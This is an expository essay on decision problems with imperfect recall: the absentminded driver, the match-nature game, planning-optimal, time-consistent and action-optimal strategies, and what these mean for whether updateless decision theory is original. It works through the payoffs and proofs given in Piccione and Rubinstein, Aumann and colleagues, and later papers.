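# Imperfect-recall games, planning-stage optimality and the originality of updateless decision theory

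## Plans, information sets and forgetting

Under updateless decision theory, a rational agent always acts on the policy that looked best before it learned anything. Game theorists had long modelled a player as choosing a complete plan before play begins, and in 1997 several of them debated, in a special issue of *Games and Economic Behavior*, whether an agent who forgets should keep to such a plan. Whether updateless decision theory's rule is original or was already part of game theory depends on what game theorists meant by a plan, by information and by forgetting.

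### A one-player game tree

Game theorists draw a decision that unfolds over time as a tree, even when only one agent is deciding. Play starts at the root and follows branches until it ends at a leaf, which carries a number called the payoff. Each branching point, or node, is either a chance node, where fixed probabilities determine which branch play takes, or a decision node, where the agent chooses. The decision nodes are grouped into information sets, and the agent cannot tell apart nodes in the same set. These nodes must all offer the same actions, because otherwise the agent could use the available actions to distinguish them. The agent knows the whole tree and can be unsure only about which node play has reached.

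A small tree shows all the parts. It comes from Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, the paper that started the 1997 argument. Halpern and Pass (2022) call it the match-nature game in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*. Chance moves left or right with probability 1/2 each. The agent sees the move and either stops or continues. If it continues, it forgets which way chance went and must choose left or right.

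| Chance's move | Agent stops | Continues, then left | Continues, then right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 | 3 | −6 |
| Right | 2 | −2 | 4 |

The agent has three information sets here: one after it sees chance move left, one after it sees chance move right, and a third that contains both later nodes.

A pure strategy names one action for each information set, including sets that play will never reach if the agent follows the strategy. With two actions at each of three sets, the match-nature game has eight pure strategies. None of them assigns "left" to one of the later nodes and "right" to the other, because the agent could not carry out such an instruction. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies. The agent draws one pure strategy before play and follows it throughout. A behavioural strategy assigns probabilities to the actions at each information set, and the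 agent draws afresh at every visit. Decision theorists usually say "policy" where game theorists say "strategy", and mean a complete mapping from possible observations to actions.

To judge a strategy ex ante is to judge it before play starts and before the agent has learned anything. The ex ante expected payoff comes from multiplying the probabilities along the path to each leaf, multiplying the result by the leaf's payoff, and adding up over all leaves:

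U(strategy) = Σ (probability of reaching leaf z) × (payoff at z).

In the match-nature game, the plan "stop after left; continue after right, then choose right" has an expected payoff of ½·2 + ½·4 = 3, more than any other strategy. Continuing only after left and then choosing left yields 2.5, and always stopping yields 2.

### Perfect recall, imperfect recall and absentmindedness

Harold Kuhn introduced the idea of perfect recall in 1953. A player has perfect recall if the rules let them remember, at every move, everything they knew and chose at earlier moves. Piccione and Rubinstein formalize this using the agent's "experience" at a node, which is the sequence of information sets it has passed through and actions it has taken to reach that node. Recall is perfect if any two nodes in the same information set have the same experience. Otherwise it is imperfect, and at some decision point the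 agent lacks information it once had.

An agent can have perfect recall without knowing everything. If the agent in the match-nature game never saw chance's move, it would have perfect recall, because it would have nothing to forget, but it could do no better than stop for 2. In the original tree, it sees the move and later forgets it, and can get an expected payoff of 3. If it remembered the move, it would continue every time and match, for ½·3 + ½·4 = 3.5, so forgetting lowers its best expected payoff by 0.5. Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, measure the value of memory by the same kind of comparison. They split the information sets just finely enough to restore perfect recall, which gives the agent only information it once had.

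An agent can also forget its own move. Suppose it chooses left or right, forgets the choice, and chooses again. It gets 2 for choosing right twice, 1 for left twice and 0 for a mismatch. *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall*, a 2020 paper, distinguishes this kind of forgetting from the loss of a signal, as in the match-nature game. In this example, forgetting does not lower the best payoff the agent can get. An agent that has planned "right, then right" gets 2 whether or not it remembers its first move, because the plan already specifies the second.

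That presupposes an agent that still knows its plan, and Halpern and Pass point out that this can matter a great deal. If the match-nature payoffs after a right move by chance are changed to −6 for left and 3 for right, the two halves of the tree mirror each other and two plans tie for best: continue only after left and then choose left, or continue only after right and then choose right. An agent that reaches the last information set and has forgotten which plan it adopted cannot work that out from the tree. Halpern and Pass suggest that a prudent agent might stop in both cases. Game theorists usually assume, often without saying so, that players know their own strategies.

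Absentmindedness is the form of imperfect recall in which one path of play passes through the same information set more than once. In Piccione and Rubinstein's example, a driver on a highway at night faces two exits that look alike. The payoff is 0 for taking the first exit, 4 for taking the second and 1 for driving past both. Because the driver cannot tell the two intersections apart, both belong to one information set, and a driver who continues at the first reaches that set again. The driver forgets how many moves have been made, which is a greater loss of memory than forgetting what one of them was.

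The definition does not require a failing memory. Piccione and Rubinstein observe that someone may picture every intersection perfectly and still be unable to infer that the current one is the seventeenth. They rule out notes and other outside aids because an agent with a notebook faces a different decision tree.

### When it helps to randomise

A mixed strategy randomises once over complete plans before play begins, while a behavioural strategy randomises separately at each information set. Kuhn's theorem concerns when this difference matters. As Foo and Schipper (2025) state it in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, a game has perfect recall if and only if every mixed strategy has an equivalent behavioural strategy, one that reaches each node of the tree with the same probability whatever the other players do. They credit Kuhn with both directions, but Thompson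 (1952), in *Behavior Strategies in Finite Games*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, credits Kuhn with the proof that perfect recall is sufficient and sets out to prove that it is necessary.

The game of two forgotten choices shows why the equivalence needs memory. A mixed strategy can play "left, left" half the time and "right, right" half the time, without ever mismatching. A behavioural strategy draws separately at each information set, so any that can produce both matching pairs can also produce a mismatch. In the driver's case, a behavioural strategy can reach an outcome that no mixed strategy can. Both pure strategies, "always exit" and "always continue", miss the second exit, and so does every mixture of them, but a driver who continues with probability p at each intersection takes the second exit with probability p(1 − p).

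The 2026 paper *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* treats behavioural strategies as the canonical choice for agents who forget. This seems right for a lone agent, because a mixed strategy requires it to remember the result of an initial lottery until the end of play. Halpern and Pass also allow lotteries over behavioural strategies, because games with several players may have no equilibrium without them.

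A lone agent gains nothing from a mixed strategy, because the strategy's expected payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs of its pure strategies and cannot exceed the highest of them. A behavioural strategy can do better than every pure strategy, but only under absentmindedness. Piccione and Rubinstein credit this result to the mathematician John Isbell, who published it in 1957, and prove it again as their Proposition 1.

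The reason is short. Without absentmindedness, no path visits an information set twice, so the probability of an action there enters the expected payoff at most once along any path, and the payoff is linear in it. In the match-nature game, let a and b be the probabilities of continuing after left and after right, and q the probability of choosing right at the end. Then

U = 2 + a(1 − 9q)/2 + b(3q − 2).

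With any two of the three numbers fixed, U is linear in the third, so it has a maximum at 0 or 1. The agent can therefore move each probability to 0 or 1 in turn without lowering U, and ends with a pure strategy at least as good as the original. This argument fails under absentmindedness, because the same probability occurs more than once on a path. If the driver got 1 for the second exit and 0 for everything else, the expected payoff would be p(1 − p), which is 0 for both pure strategies and ¼ at p = ½. Proposition 1 extends this example to every tree with absentmindedness. Such a tree has a leaf that requires different actions at two visits to the same information set. If that leaf has a payoff of 1 and all the others have 0, randomising is strictly better than any pure strategy.

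### The forgetful agent as an organisation

Piccione and Rubinstein report that Isbell also interpreted the decision-maker in these trees as an organisation. Its members share the same interests, act at different points and follow instructions issued beforehand. The full set of instructions is the strategy. What looks like forgetting arises because the members cannot communicate properly or because the instructions have to stay simple. Thompson had already suggested in 1952 that a "player" might be a team whose members can neither agree on a common strategy between plays nor communicate adequately during a play.

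On this reading, the match-nature game has two lookouts and a field officer. Each lookout sees one of chance's possible moves and can call the operation off. The officer learns only that the operation is going ahead. None of them forgets anything, and there is nothing odd about judging their instructions as a whole and in advance, as a head office does when it writes them.

Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, apply this reading to a content recommendation system that runs on many people's phones, out of contact with its operators for a day. The operators want to learn which content works. If every phone follows the same deterministic rule, all users see the same thing and the operators learn very little, so they have each phone randomise. Like the absentminded driver, the system follows one set of instructions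 many times and cannot tell the occasions apart.

### When the best plan stays best

Piccione and Rubinstein call a strategy time-consistent if the agent, on reaching any information set, would not want to replace it for the rest of play. Most of the later argument depends on the standard result that, under perfect recall, a strategy is best ex ante if and only if it is time-consistent.

To see why, take an information set that the agent might reach. The ex ante payoff is the contribution from paths that miss this set, plus the probability of reaching it times the expected payoff from there on. An agent with perfect recall can change its instructions for this set and everything after it without affecting any other branch, because no later information set mixes nodes that came through this one with nodes that did not. So any improvement it finds on arrival would also have been an improvement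 in advance. The converse holds because chance alone determines which information set the agent reaches first. A strategy that is best from each possible first set onward is therefore best overall.

Imperfect recall can break the link. The best plan in the match-nature game is to stop after chance moves left, which pays 2. But once the agent sees that chance has moved left, it would rather continue and choose left at the last information set, which pays 3. Choosing left there also applies when chance moves right, where it turns a payoff of 4 into −2. Halpern and Pass note that an agent who switches plans only when it sees left ends up acting differently at two nodes it supposedly cannot tell apart. If it can remember having switched, the information set no longer describes what it knows. The lookout in the organisation would also like to switch plans but cannot tell the field officer.

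Piccione and Rubinstein prove that the equivalence survives some kinds of forgetting. It holds if there is no absentmindedness and if, whenever the paths to two nodes in the same information set split at a chance move, both paths have passed through the same information sets. An agent that forgets only its own moves, in a tree without chance moves, meets this condition. Where the equivalence fails, it can fail in both directions, so a time-consistent strategy may not be the best one.

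In 1956 Robert Strotz had already analysed plans that people abandon because their tastes change. Battigalli (1997), a contribution to the same debate, stresses that under imperfect recall the agent's preferences over outcomes stay the same. He also remarks that game theorists regarded perfect recall as a rationality assumption, and Foo and Schipper report that nearly all of the literature still makes it. This matters for priority because a theorist who assumes perfect recall and has players choose their strategies in advance has not taken a side on whether to keep to a plan against one's later judgement. Under that assumption, the plan and the later judgement never conflict.

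Where they do conflict, it matters how the agent rates an act at the moment of acting, and philosophers have two main rules for this. Causal decision theory rates an act by what it brings about, so outcomes must depend on the option in a way that is "causal rather than merely evidential" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Decision Theory*). Evidential decision theory rates an act by what one would expect given that the agent does it. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces the difference to the states of the world against which the agent compares its acts. These states must be causally independent of the acts under the causal rule and probabilistically independent of them under the evidential rule.

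Tewolde and colleagues describe two ways to consider a new action in a game tree. A causal reasoner holds its behaviour fixed at every other node, including other nodes in the same information set. An evidential reasoner supposes that it would act in the new way throughout that set. Berker and colleagues note that the two approaches give the same equilibria without absentmindedness, since no path of play passes through the same information set twice. The absentminded driver may pass through the same set twice, and so has to decide whether a choice at this intersection is also a choice at the other one.

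## The absentminded driver's plan and its revision on the road

In Piccione and Rubinstein's story, the driver is in a bar, planning a midnight trip home. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and driving past both leads to a night at a motel (payoff 1). The driver already knows at the bar that the two intersections will look alike.

### Without a coin to toss

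If the driver cannot randomise, the only two plans are to exit at every intersection, for a payoff of 0, or to continue at every intersection, for a payoff of 1. So the driver sets out intending to continue.

The driver reaches an intersection. Someone who always continues passes both intersections, so it seems reasonable to assign probability 1/2 to being at each. Exiting yields 0 at the first and 4 at the second, for an expected payoff of ½·0 + ½·4 = 2. This is twice the plan's payoff, so the driver now wants to exit.

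A driver who acts on this argument exits at the first intersection and gets 0. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that the argument also undermines itself. If the driver would exit at any intersection, he must be at the first one, where it is better to continue. But if he decides to continue, the probability that he is at the first intersection returns to 1/2, and exiting looks better again.

Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, do not find this version particularly interesting. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), replying to several critics in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, say that the paradox appears here at full strength. They argue that rationality means choosing well from a given set of alternatives, and that nothing guarantees the set includes a randomising device.

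### The best random plan

With a coin of adjustable bias, the driver can continue with probability p at each intersection. The trip ends at the motel with probability p², at home with probability p(1 − p) and in the disastrous area with probability 1 − p. Its expected payoff is

V(p) = p² + 4p(1 − p) = 4p − 3p².

The slope, 4 − 6p, is zero at p = 2/3, where V = 4/3. A fair coin yields 5/4, and always continuing yields 1. The plan p = 2/3 is therefore planning-optimal, meaning it has the highest ex ante expected payoff, although it gets the driver home with a probability of only 2/9.

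### Second thoughts at the intersection

To reconsider the plan on the road, the driver needs a self-locating belief, which is a probability of being at one rather than another of the points that look the same. Let a be the probability of being at the first intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein take it from long-run frequencies. Over 300 trips with p = 2/3, the driver visits the first intersection 300 times and the second 200 times, so 3/5 of all visits are to the first. For any p there are p visits to the second intersection for each visit to the first, so

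a = 1/(1 + p).

Piccione and Rubinstein call a belief consistent with a strategy if it matches these frequencies at every information set the strategy reaches. Without absentmindedness, this is the same as Bayes' rule. In the driver's case it only looks like Bayes' rule, because the probabilities of reaching the two intersections add up to 1 + p, which is more than 1. There are other ways to form the belief, one of which they themselves consider reasonable.

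From the first intersection the whole trip lies ahead, and a given p is worth 4p − 3p². From the second there is only one choice left, worth p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 3p. A driver who can choose a new p for the rest of the trip therefore maximises

W(p) = a(4p − 3p²) + (1 − a)(4 − 3p) = 4(1 − a) + (7a − 3)p − 3ap².

If the driver holds fixed the probability *a* of being at the first intersection, expected payoff is highest at p = (7*a* − 3)/(6*a*), or at p = 0 if that is negative. This equals the planned 2/3 only when *a* = 1, meaning the driver is sure of being at the first intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein find such a belief unreasonable. With *a* = 3/5 the best p is 1/3, so the driver wants to exit twice as often as planned. Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, gives an expected payoff of 9/5 for the revised p and 8/5 for the original plan.

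A driver who acts on the apparent gain of 1/5 every time does not get it. Switching to p = 1/3 at the first intersection and keeping to it gives an expected payoff of V(1/3) = 1, the same as never exiting. Schwarz adds that an outsider could make money from a driver who changes plans like this by charging the driver to switch coins.

The illusion arises because W evaluates the new plan using arrivals at the second intersection that the new plan would have prevented. Under the original plan, 200 of the 300 trips reach that intersection, and W counts all 200 when valuing the switch. If the driver had used p = 1/3 from the start, only 100 trips would have got that far. Schwarz considers it a mistake to hold a fixed and notes that Aumann and colleagues had already pointed this out. Holding a fixed has some justification, since a change of mind now cannot alter how the driver got here. But a driver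 at the second intersection had the same thoughts at the first, and would presumably have changed plans there too.

Even a driver who keeps to the plan values the trip differently on the road. It is worth 4/3 at the bar but seems to be worth 8/5 at an intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein report that Joseph Halpern and Adam Grove noticed a consequence of this difference. While still at the bar, such a driver would think 4/3 a fair price for giving up the trip, but would refuse the same offer at the first intersection, even though the driver knew all along that the intersection would come.

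### The plan that confirms itself

Is there a p that the driver would not want to revise? Suppose the driver has been using some p and believes a = 1/(1 + p). Putting this belief into (7a − 3)/(6a) gives the best new probability of continuing:

7/6 − (1 + p)/2 = 2/3 − p/2.

Revision leaves the plan unchanged only if this equals p, which happens only at p = 4/9. The driver then exits with probability 5/9 and assigns probability 9/13 to being at the first intersection. Starting from p = 2/3, repeated revision gives 1/3, then 1/2, then 5/12, with each value on the other side of 4/9 from the previous one and half as far away.

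This stability comes with a lower payoff. The ex ante value of p = 4/9 is 32/27, or about 1.19, which is less than the driver would get by flipping a fair coin.

Piccione and Rubinstein use a thought experiment to argue that 4/9 is of interest. A program computes the rational probability of continuing for any problem of the driver's form, and the driver runs it at each intersection. The driver then types Y to act on the result, or N to erase the program and install one that always continues with some other probability p\*. One would expect a driver who trusts the program to type Y whatever p\* is. But if the program's answer is 2/3 and the driver has typed Y before, the driver assigns probability 3/5 to being at the first intersection, and typing N gives a higher expected payoff for every p\* between 0 and 2/3. Only an answer of 4/9 passes the test for every p\*. Piccione and Rubinstein admit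 that it is easy to find another test that 4/9 fails.

This passage mistakenly gives 5/9 as the probability of continuing, though an earlier page of the same reply correctly gives it as the probability of exiting. The original article makes a similar mistake near its end, where it gives 2/3 as the planned probability of exiting. The notation in Halpern and Pass may also confuse readers, because they use p for the probability of exiting, so their best plan is p = 1/3.

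### Letting the belief move with the choice

A driver might try to repair the revision by recomputing the belief for each p under consideration. This seems sensible, since whatever the driver chooses here the driver will also choose at the other intersection. Substituting a = 1/(1 + p) into W gives

(8p − 6p²)/(1 + p),

which has its maximum at p = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53. Schwarz derives this formula and gives its maximum value as about 1.67.

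This removes the problem of the impossible arrivals but counts each payoff twice. The numerator is exactly 2V(p), twice the expected payoff of the trip, because the first exit pays 0 and every trip that earns anything therefore passes through both intersections. In the 300 trips with p = 2/3, the driver earns 400, but adding up the payoff still to come at each of the 500 visits gives 800. Dividing 800 by 500 gives the 8/5 that the driver seemed to expect.

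Double counting alone would not change the driver's choice, since 2V(p) and V(p) both have their maximum at 2/3. The optimum moves because the driver also divides by 1 + p, the average number of intersections visited per trip. When p falls from 2/3 to 0.53, the payoff per trip falls from 1.33 to about 1.28, but the number of visits falls proportionally more, from 1.67 to 1.53, so the average per visit rises. The driver is maximising an average over intersections, although the payoff comes once per trip. Schwarz instead attributes the problem to the belief a = 1/(1 + p), and shows that a different belief makes 2/3 optimal again.

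| Probability of continuing | Where it comes from | Expected payoff of the trip |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | Best plan at the bar | 1.33 |
| about 0.53 | Best on the road if the belief moves with the choice | 1.28 |
| 4/9 | The only plan the driver would not revise | 1.19 |
| 1/3 | Revision of the 2/3 plan with the belief held at 3/5 | 1.00 |

### Two principles in conflict

Piccione and Rubinstein see a conflict between two ways of reasoning. The first, which they call a quite minimal principle of rationality, is that a person who has chosen the best plan need not check it again when acting unless their information or preferences have changed. The driver knew an intersection would come and still wants the same things, so the plan stands. The second is that a person should always maximise expected payoff given their present beliefs, which implies that the driver should change the plan.

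Between making a plan and carrying it out, the driver only arrives at an intersection. The driver's tastes don't change, as they do in the plans Strotz analysed, and the driver receives no news about chance events.

The second principle may not apply here. Piccione and Rubinstein observe that in Leonard Savage's theory of choice, the standard foundation for maximising expected utility, a state of the world does not depend on what the agent does. "Being at the second intersection" does depend on it, because the driver gets there only by continuing at the first. One could therefore refuse to maximise expected utility using beliefs whose probabilities depend on the choice being evaluated. They mention this as a possible resolution without adopting it, although they do say that committing to the ex ante optimal strategy is the normative rule.

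The conflict can arise even when the best plan does not involve randomising. In another of their examples, the agent passes two junctions that look alike and then makes a third choice at a place it can recognise. Going left all three times pays 1, going left, right and right pays 3, and everything else pays 0. The best plan, even with coins available, is to go left throughout. But when an agent following that plan reaches one of the two similar junctions, it assigns probability 1/2 to each, so turning right from there on has an expected payoff of 1.5, compared with 1 for keeping to the plan.

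### What time consistency asks

The formal definition of time consistency makes clear how much freedom it gives the agent. Take a strategy b and the belief μ that is consistent with it. The strategy is time-consistent if, at every information set X that it reaches with positive probability, and for every alternative strategy b′,

Σ μ(h) × U(b from h) ≥ Σ μ(h) × U(b′ from h),

where the sums run over the nodes h in X and U is the expected payoff of following a strategy from that node to the end.

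The belief on both sides comes from b, the strategy the agent has followed so far, so a stays fixed in the driver's revision. The alternative b′ governs all the rest of play, including any return to X, so the driver chooses a new p for both intersections at once. Aumann and colleagues instead allow the driver to change only the present move, with the choice at the other intersection held fixed, and find "no paradox or inconsistency".

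Piccione and Rubinstein call their criterion very strong and do not offer it as an account of how people decide. It assumes that the agent can commit to the new strategy, and an agent that expects to reconsider again would be naive to count on that.

### The same conflict without absentmindedness

In the match-nature game, the agent's best plan is to stop for 2 after seeing chance move left, even though continuing and guessing left would pay 3. After seeing chance move right, the agent has no reason to deviate from the plan. Halpern and Pass point out that no single strategy seems best in both situations, since one calls for a later guess of left and the other for a later guess of right. The agent is certain to see one move or the other, so this game has no time-consistent strategy, whereas the absentminded driver has one, continuing with probability 4/9.

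This agent also differs from the driver in that it has seen chance's move. The minimal principle requires an agent to keep to its plan only when the agent has learned nothing new, so the principle does not require this agent to stop. Someone who thinks it should stop anyway needs a stronger principle, which requires keeping to the best advance plan even after an observation that makes another course look better.

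Whether the agent can change its plan depends on what it can carry forward. Battigalli asked how an agent at the earlier information set could plan to change its behaviour at a later one, where it could not tell that it had departed from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein accept this objection when the agent is a team with poor communication, but reply that it is sometimes possible to pass on orders without the information behind them. An officer may be unable to describe the enemy's position to the artillery but still able to order it to fire. Likewise, a person may forget a detailed report but remember the conclusion they drew from it.

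The reply is right about officers, but it changes the problem. In the match-nature game, an agent that could carry forward "guess left" after one move and "guess right" after the other would continue every time and average 3.5, as it would with perfect memory. Piccione and Rubinstein recognise this difficulty in the original article, where they say a complete model should state whether the agent can choose when to decide and how far it can use what it knows now to influence a later choice.

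### When the conflict cannot arise

A strategy can also be time-consistent without being the best, even in games without absentmindedness. Kline (2005), in *Imperfect recall and the relationships between solution concepts in extensive games*, describes a one-player game in which only one strategy passes a somewhat stricter test than time consistency. That strategy is worth 3/2, while another is worth 2.

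The following tree produces the same two figures. Chance moves left or right with equal probability. If it moves right, the agent sees the move and can stop for a payoff of 2 or continue. If chance moves left, or if the agent continues after right, the agent makes a final choice between "safe" and "bold" without being able to tell which way chance went.

| | Safe | Bold |
|---|---|---|
| Chance moved left | 2 | 0 |
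| Chance moved right and the agent continued | 0 | 3 |

Suppose the agent plans to continue and be bold. At the final choice it thinks left and right equally likely, so being bold is worth 1.5 and being safe is worth 1. After seeing chance move right, it expects 3 from continuing, so it does not want to stop. The agent therefore has no reason to change the plan at either information set, and the plan's ex ante payoff is 1.5. Stopping after right and being safe after left would yield 2. The agent never switches to that plan because each half of it looks bad without the other, and at no information set can the agent reconsider both halves while taking both of chance's possible moves into account. Kline makes the general point that a player can maximise for the remainder of the game without maximising for the whole of it.

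None of this can happen in the problems covered by Piccione and Rubinstein's Proposition 2, which shows that the best plan and the time-consistent one coincide under some kinds of forgetting. The proposition rules out absentmindedness. It also requires that if two paths split at a chance move and later meet in one information set, they have passed through the same information sets before meeting. The match-nature game breaks this condition because one path passes through "saw left" and the other through "saw right". The safe-or-bold tree breaks it because only one of the paths to the final choice includes an earlier decision.

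The proof shows why the condition works. Suppose that at some information set X the agent finds a better way to continue. The new instructions also apply at later nodes that play can reach without going through X, which can cause harm, as happened in the match-nature game. So let the agent use separate instructions for nodes that come through X and nodes that do not. Without absentmindedness, some pure strategy in this enlarged problem does at least as well as any random one. A pure strategy fixes the agent's own moves, so the paths to two nodes that play can reach can diverge only at a chance move. If the nodes share an information set, the condition implies that both came through X or neither did. The separate instructions therefore never conflict at a node that play can reach, so the agent can merge them into one ordinary strategy, and the improvement was already available at the planning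 stage.

Kline describes the players covered by this result as remembering everything they observed but possibly forgetting what they did, a property called occurrence memory. This property is slightly narrower than Piccione and Rubinstein's condition, which restricts only paths that chance has separated.

Kline extended the equivalence in 2002 to a weaker condition, A-loss recall, which also allows a player to forget observations, provided that the player forgets some of their own past actions along with them. The equivalence is not guaranteed outside this class. In an example without absentmindedness from *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016), a player who picks the best action at each information set separately can still end up with 2, while the best plan yields (5 − ε)/2, or nearly 2.5 for small ε.

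## Optimality at the moment of action

Piccione and Rubinstein let a driver who reconsiders at an intersection choose a new p for the rest of the trip. Aumann, Hart and Perry object, in a passage that Piccione and Rubinstein quote, that a driver at an intersection "can determine the action only there, and not at the other intersection". They add that the driver will reason the same way at both intersections, and knows it. So the driver should expect to behave at the other intersection as planned, and should treat that behaviour as fixed when deciding what to do at this one.

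Aumann and colleagues call a strategy action-optimal if it survives this check, meaning that the player cannot do better by changing the current action while behaviour at all other decision points stays fixed. Piccione and Rubinstein had described the same test in their original article as the "modified multiself approach", and they thank Aumann and Roger Myerson for helping to shape it. The approach modifies Strotz's model, which splits a person into separate selves, one for each information set. In Strotz's model, one self would control both intersections because they belong to the same information set. The modified version also separates the visits, so the driver has a "twin-self" at the other intersection whose behaviour the driver cannot change.

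### Checking the driver's plan

Suppose the driver has planned p = 2/3 and assigns probability 3/5 to being at the first intersection. Exiting now has an expected payoff of

3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5.

Continuing is worth 1 at the second intersection. At the first it leads to the twin, who exits for 4 with probability 1/3 and drives on for 1 with probability 2/3, which is worth 2 on average. Continuing now therefore has an expected payoff of

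3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5.

Since both actions are worth the same, the driver has no reason to change the plan.

The apparent gain of 1/5 from switching to p = 1/3 has disappeared because it depended on the driver also exiting more often at the second intersection, and a driver who controls only the present move cannot count on that. The gain arose only if the driver was at the first intersection (probability 3/5), continued anyway (probability 1/3) and then exited more often at the second, which raised the value of arriving there by 1, from 2 to 3. Multiplying these gives 3/5 × 1/3 × 1 = 1/5.

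With any other plan, the two actions differ in value. If the driver has been using p and forms beliefs from frequencies, continuing is worth more than exiting by

(4 − 6p)/(1 + p).

This is positive below 2/3 and negative above it, so 2/3 is the only action-optimal strategy in this problem.

The result depends on the driver's belief about which intersection this is. Suppose the driver is at the first intersection with probability a and the twin continues with probability 2/3. Exiting is then worth 4(1 − a) and continuing is worth 1 + a, which are equal only at a = 3/5. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that the best plan fails the test under the other way of forming beliefs that they find reasonable, in which the driver splits the probability of each complete trip equally among the intersections it passes. That gives a = 2/3, so continuing is worth 5/3 and exiting only 4/3.

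It also depends on the driver being able to randomise. Without a coin, the best plan is to always continue, but a driver following that plan expects 2 from exiting at an intersection and 1 from continuing. "Always exit" is not action-optimal either, because a driver following it must be at the first intersection, where continuing and then exiting at the second would yield 4. So this driver has no action-optimal strategy, and the proposal does not resolve this version of the paradox.

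### Why the best plan always passes

The driver's success is an instance of a general result for agents that can randomise. Piccione and Rubinstein's Proposition 3 shows that, in any finite decision tree, every planning-optimal behavioural strategy is action-optimal if beliefs come from frequencies.

To prove it, take a planning-optimal strategy, an information set X that it reaches, and two of the actions available there. Let x be the probability of the first action, which must be positive, and y the probability of the second. With everything else fixed, the ex ante payoff U is a polynomial in x and y. If the path to a leaf z takes the first action d(z) times at X, the probability of that leaf contains the factor x raised to the power d(z). The slope of U in x is therefore

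∂U/∂x = Σ d(z) × (P(z)/x) × (payoff at z),

where the sum runs over all leaves and P(z) is the probability of reaching z.

The number d(z) counts the nodes in X at which the path to z takes the first action. For each such node h, dividing P(z) by x removes the probability of taking the action at that one visit. What remains is the probability of reaching h, times the probability of getting from there to z once the agent has taken the action. Grouping the terms by node instead of by leaf gives

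∂U/∂x = Σ P(h) × (expected payoff from h if the agent takes the action there and then follows the strategy),

where the sum now runs over the nodes in X. Dividing by the sum of all the P(h) turns these weights into the frequency beliefs. So the slope equals the average number of visits to X multiplied by what the action is worth at the moment of acting.

If the second action were worth more than the first at the moment of acting, ∂U/∂y would be larger than ∂U/∂x. Moving a little probability from the first action to the second would then raise the ex ante payoff, which is impossible if the strategy was already the best.

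In the driver's problem, let x be the probability of continuing and y the probability of exiting, so that U = x² + 4xy. At x = 2/3 and y = 1/3, the slopes of U with respect to x and y both equal 8/3. The driver visits 5/3 intersections per trip on average, and 8/3 divided by 5/3 is again 8/5.

A test in which the agent changes one move while the twin's move stays fixed agrees with a plan that governs both because the argument uses only small changes. If the driver changes p by a tiny amount at both intersections, the chance that this alters the driver's action at both on the same trip is much smaller still. To a first approximation, the effect on the plan is therefore the sum of the effects of altering one visit at a time. A driver who cannot randomize can only make large changes, for which this approximation fails.

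Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Forgetful Passenger*, also describe the agreement between planning and acting as a general phenomenon. They want to distinguish it from the way a forgetful person's probabilities can change without any news. Their passenger has no control over the car, which exits with probability 1/2 at each of two identical intersections. Before setting out, and again at each intersection, the passenger may pay $30 for a ticket that wins $100 if the car drives past both exits. At the start the chance of winning is 1/4, so the ticket loses $5 on average. At an intersection the passenger assigns probability 2/3 to being at the first and therefore 1/3 to winning, so the ticket gains $3.33 on average.

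This is no reason to buy at the start. A passenger who buys at every intersection buys one losing ticket when the car leaves at the first exit and two tickets otherwise, both of which win if the car goes all the way. The average profit is $5 per trip. Buying at each intersection is therefore both the best plan and the best action on the road, even though the ticket is worth different amounts at the start and at an intersection. Aumann and colleagues give a second example, without absentmindedness, in which the passenger's probability is certain to rise from 1/3 to 1/2.

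Proposition 3 assumes that each decision node belongs to exactly one information set. Piccione and Rubinstein mention a kind of forgetting that does not fit this assumption, in which a driver would recognise the first intersection on reaching it but at the second cannot tell which one it is. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board drops the assumption and constructs a case in which a planning-optimal strategy is not action-optimal.

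### Stable plans that are not the best

The converse of Proposition 3 is false. The simplest counterexample is the problem of two forgotten choices, where the payoff is 2 for going right twice, 1 for going left twice and 0 for a mismatch. Suppose the agent plans to go left both times. At the first choice it expects to go left later, so left is worth 1 and right is worth 0. At the second choice it believes it went left earlier, so the values are the same. The plan is therefore action-optimal, although going right twice would give double the payoff.

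A still worse plan, going right with probability 1/3 at each choice, is also optimal at the moment of action. Left and right then have the same expected payoff each time, so changing a single choice doesn't help. The plan's ex ante payoff is only 2/3.

Time consistency gives the right answer here, because an agent that can replace its whole remaining strategy at the first choice will switch from "left, left" to "right, right". In the driver's problem, by contrast, the best plan was action-optimal but not time consistent. Limiting the agent to changing one move at a time removes the absentminded driver's illusory gains, but also real gains that require changing two moves together. The first version of updateless decision theory had a similar flaw.

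If the agent remembers its first choice, checking one action at a time is enough, provided the check includes information sets that the plan never reaches. Piccione and Rubinstein call this the "no single improvement" property. After going right, the agent would see that going right again yields 2, which makes right the better first choice. This property is one reason economists working with perfect recall seldom had to ask how much of the future an agent controls.

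Absentmindedness can also produce several stable plans at a single information set. dadadarren (2021), in *Absent-Minded Driver and Self-Locating Probabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces an example as a figure from Aumann and colleagues' paper on the driver. The road has three identical intersections. The exits pay 7, 0 and 22 in that order, and driving past all three pays 2. The ex ante payoff is

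7(1 − p) + 22p²(1 − p) + 2p³ = 7 − 7p + 22p² − 20p³.

Its slope, −7 + 44p − 60p², is zero at p = 7/30 and p = 1/2, and both are action-optimal. So is p = 0, because a driver who always exits must be at the first intersection, where exiting yields 7 and continuing would lead to the second exit, which yields 0.

| Probability of continuing | Payoff per trip, judged in advance | Payoff expected at an intersection |
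|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 7/30 | 6.31 | 6.37 |
| 1/2 | 6.5 | 7.14 |

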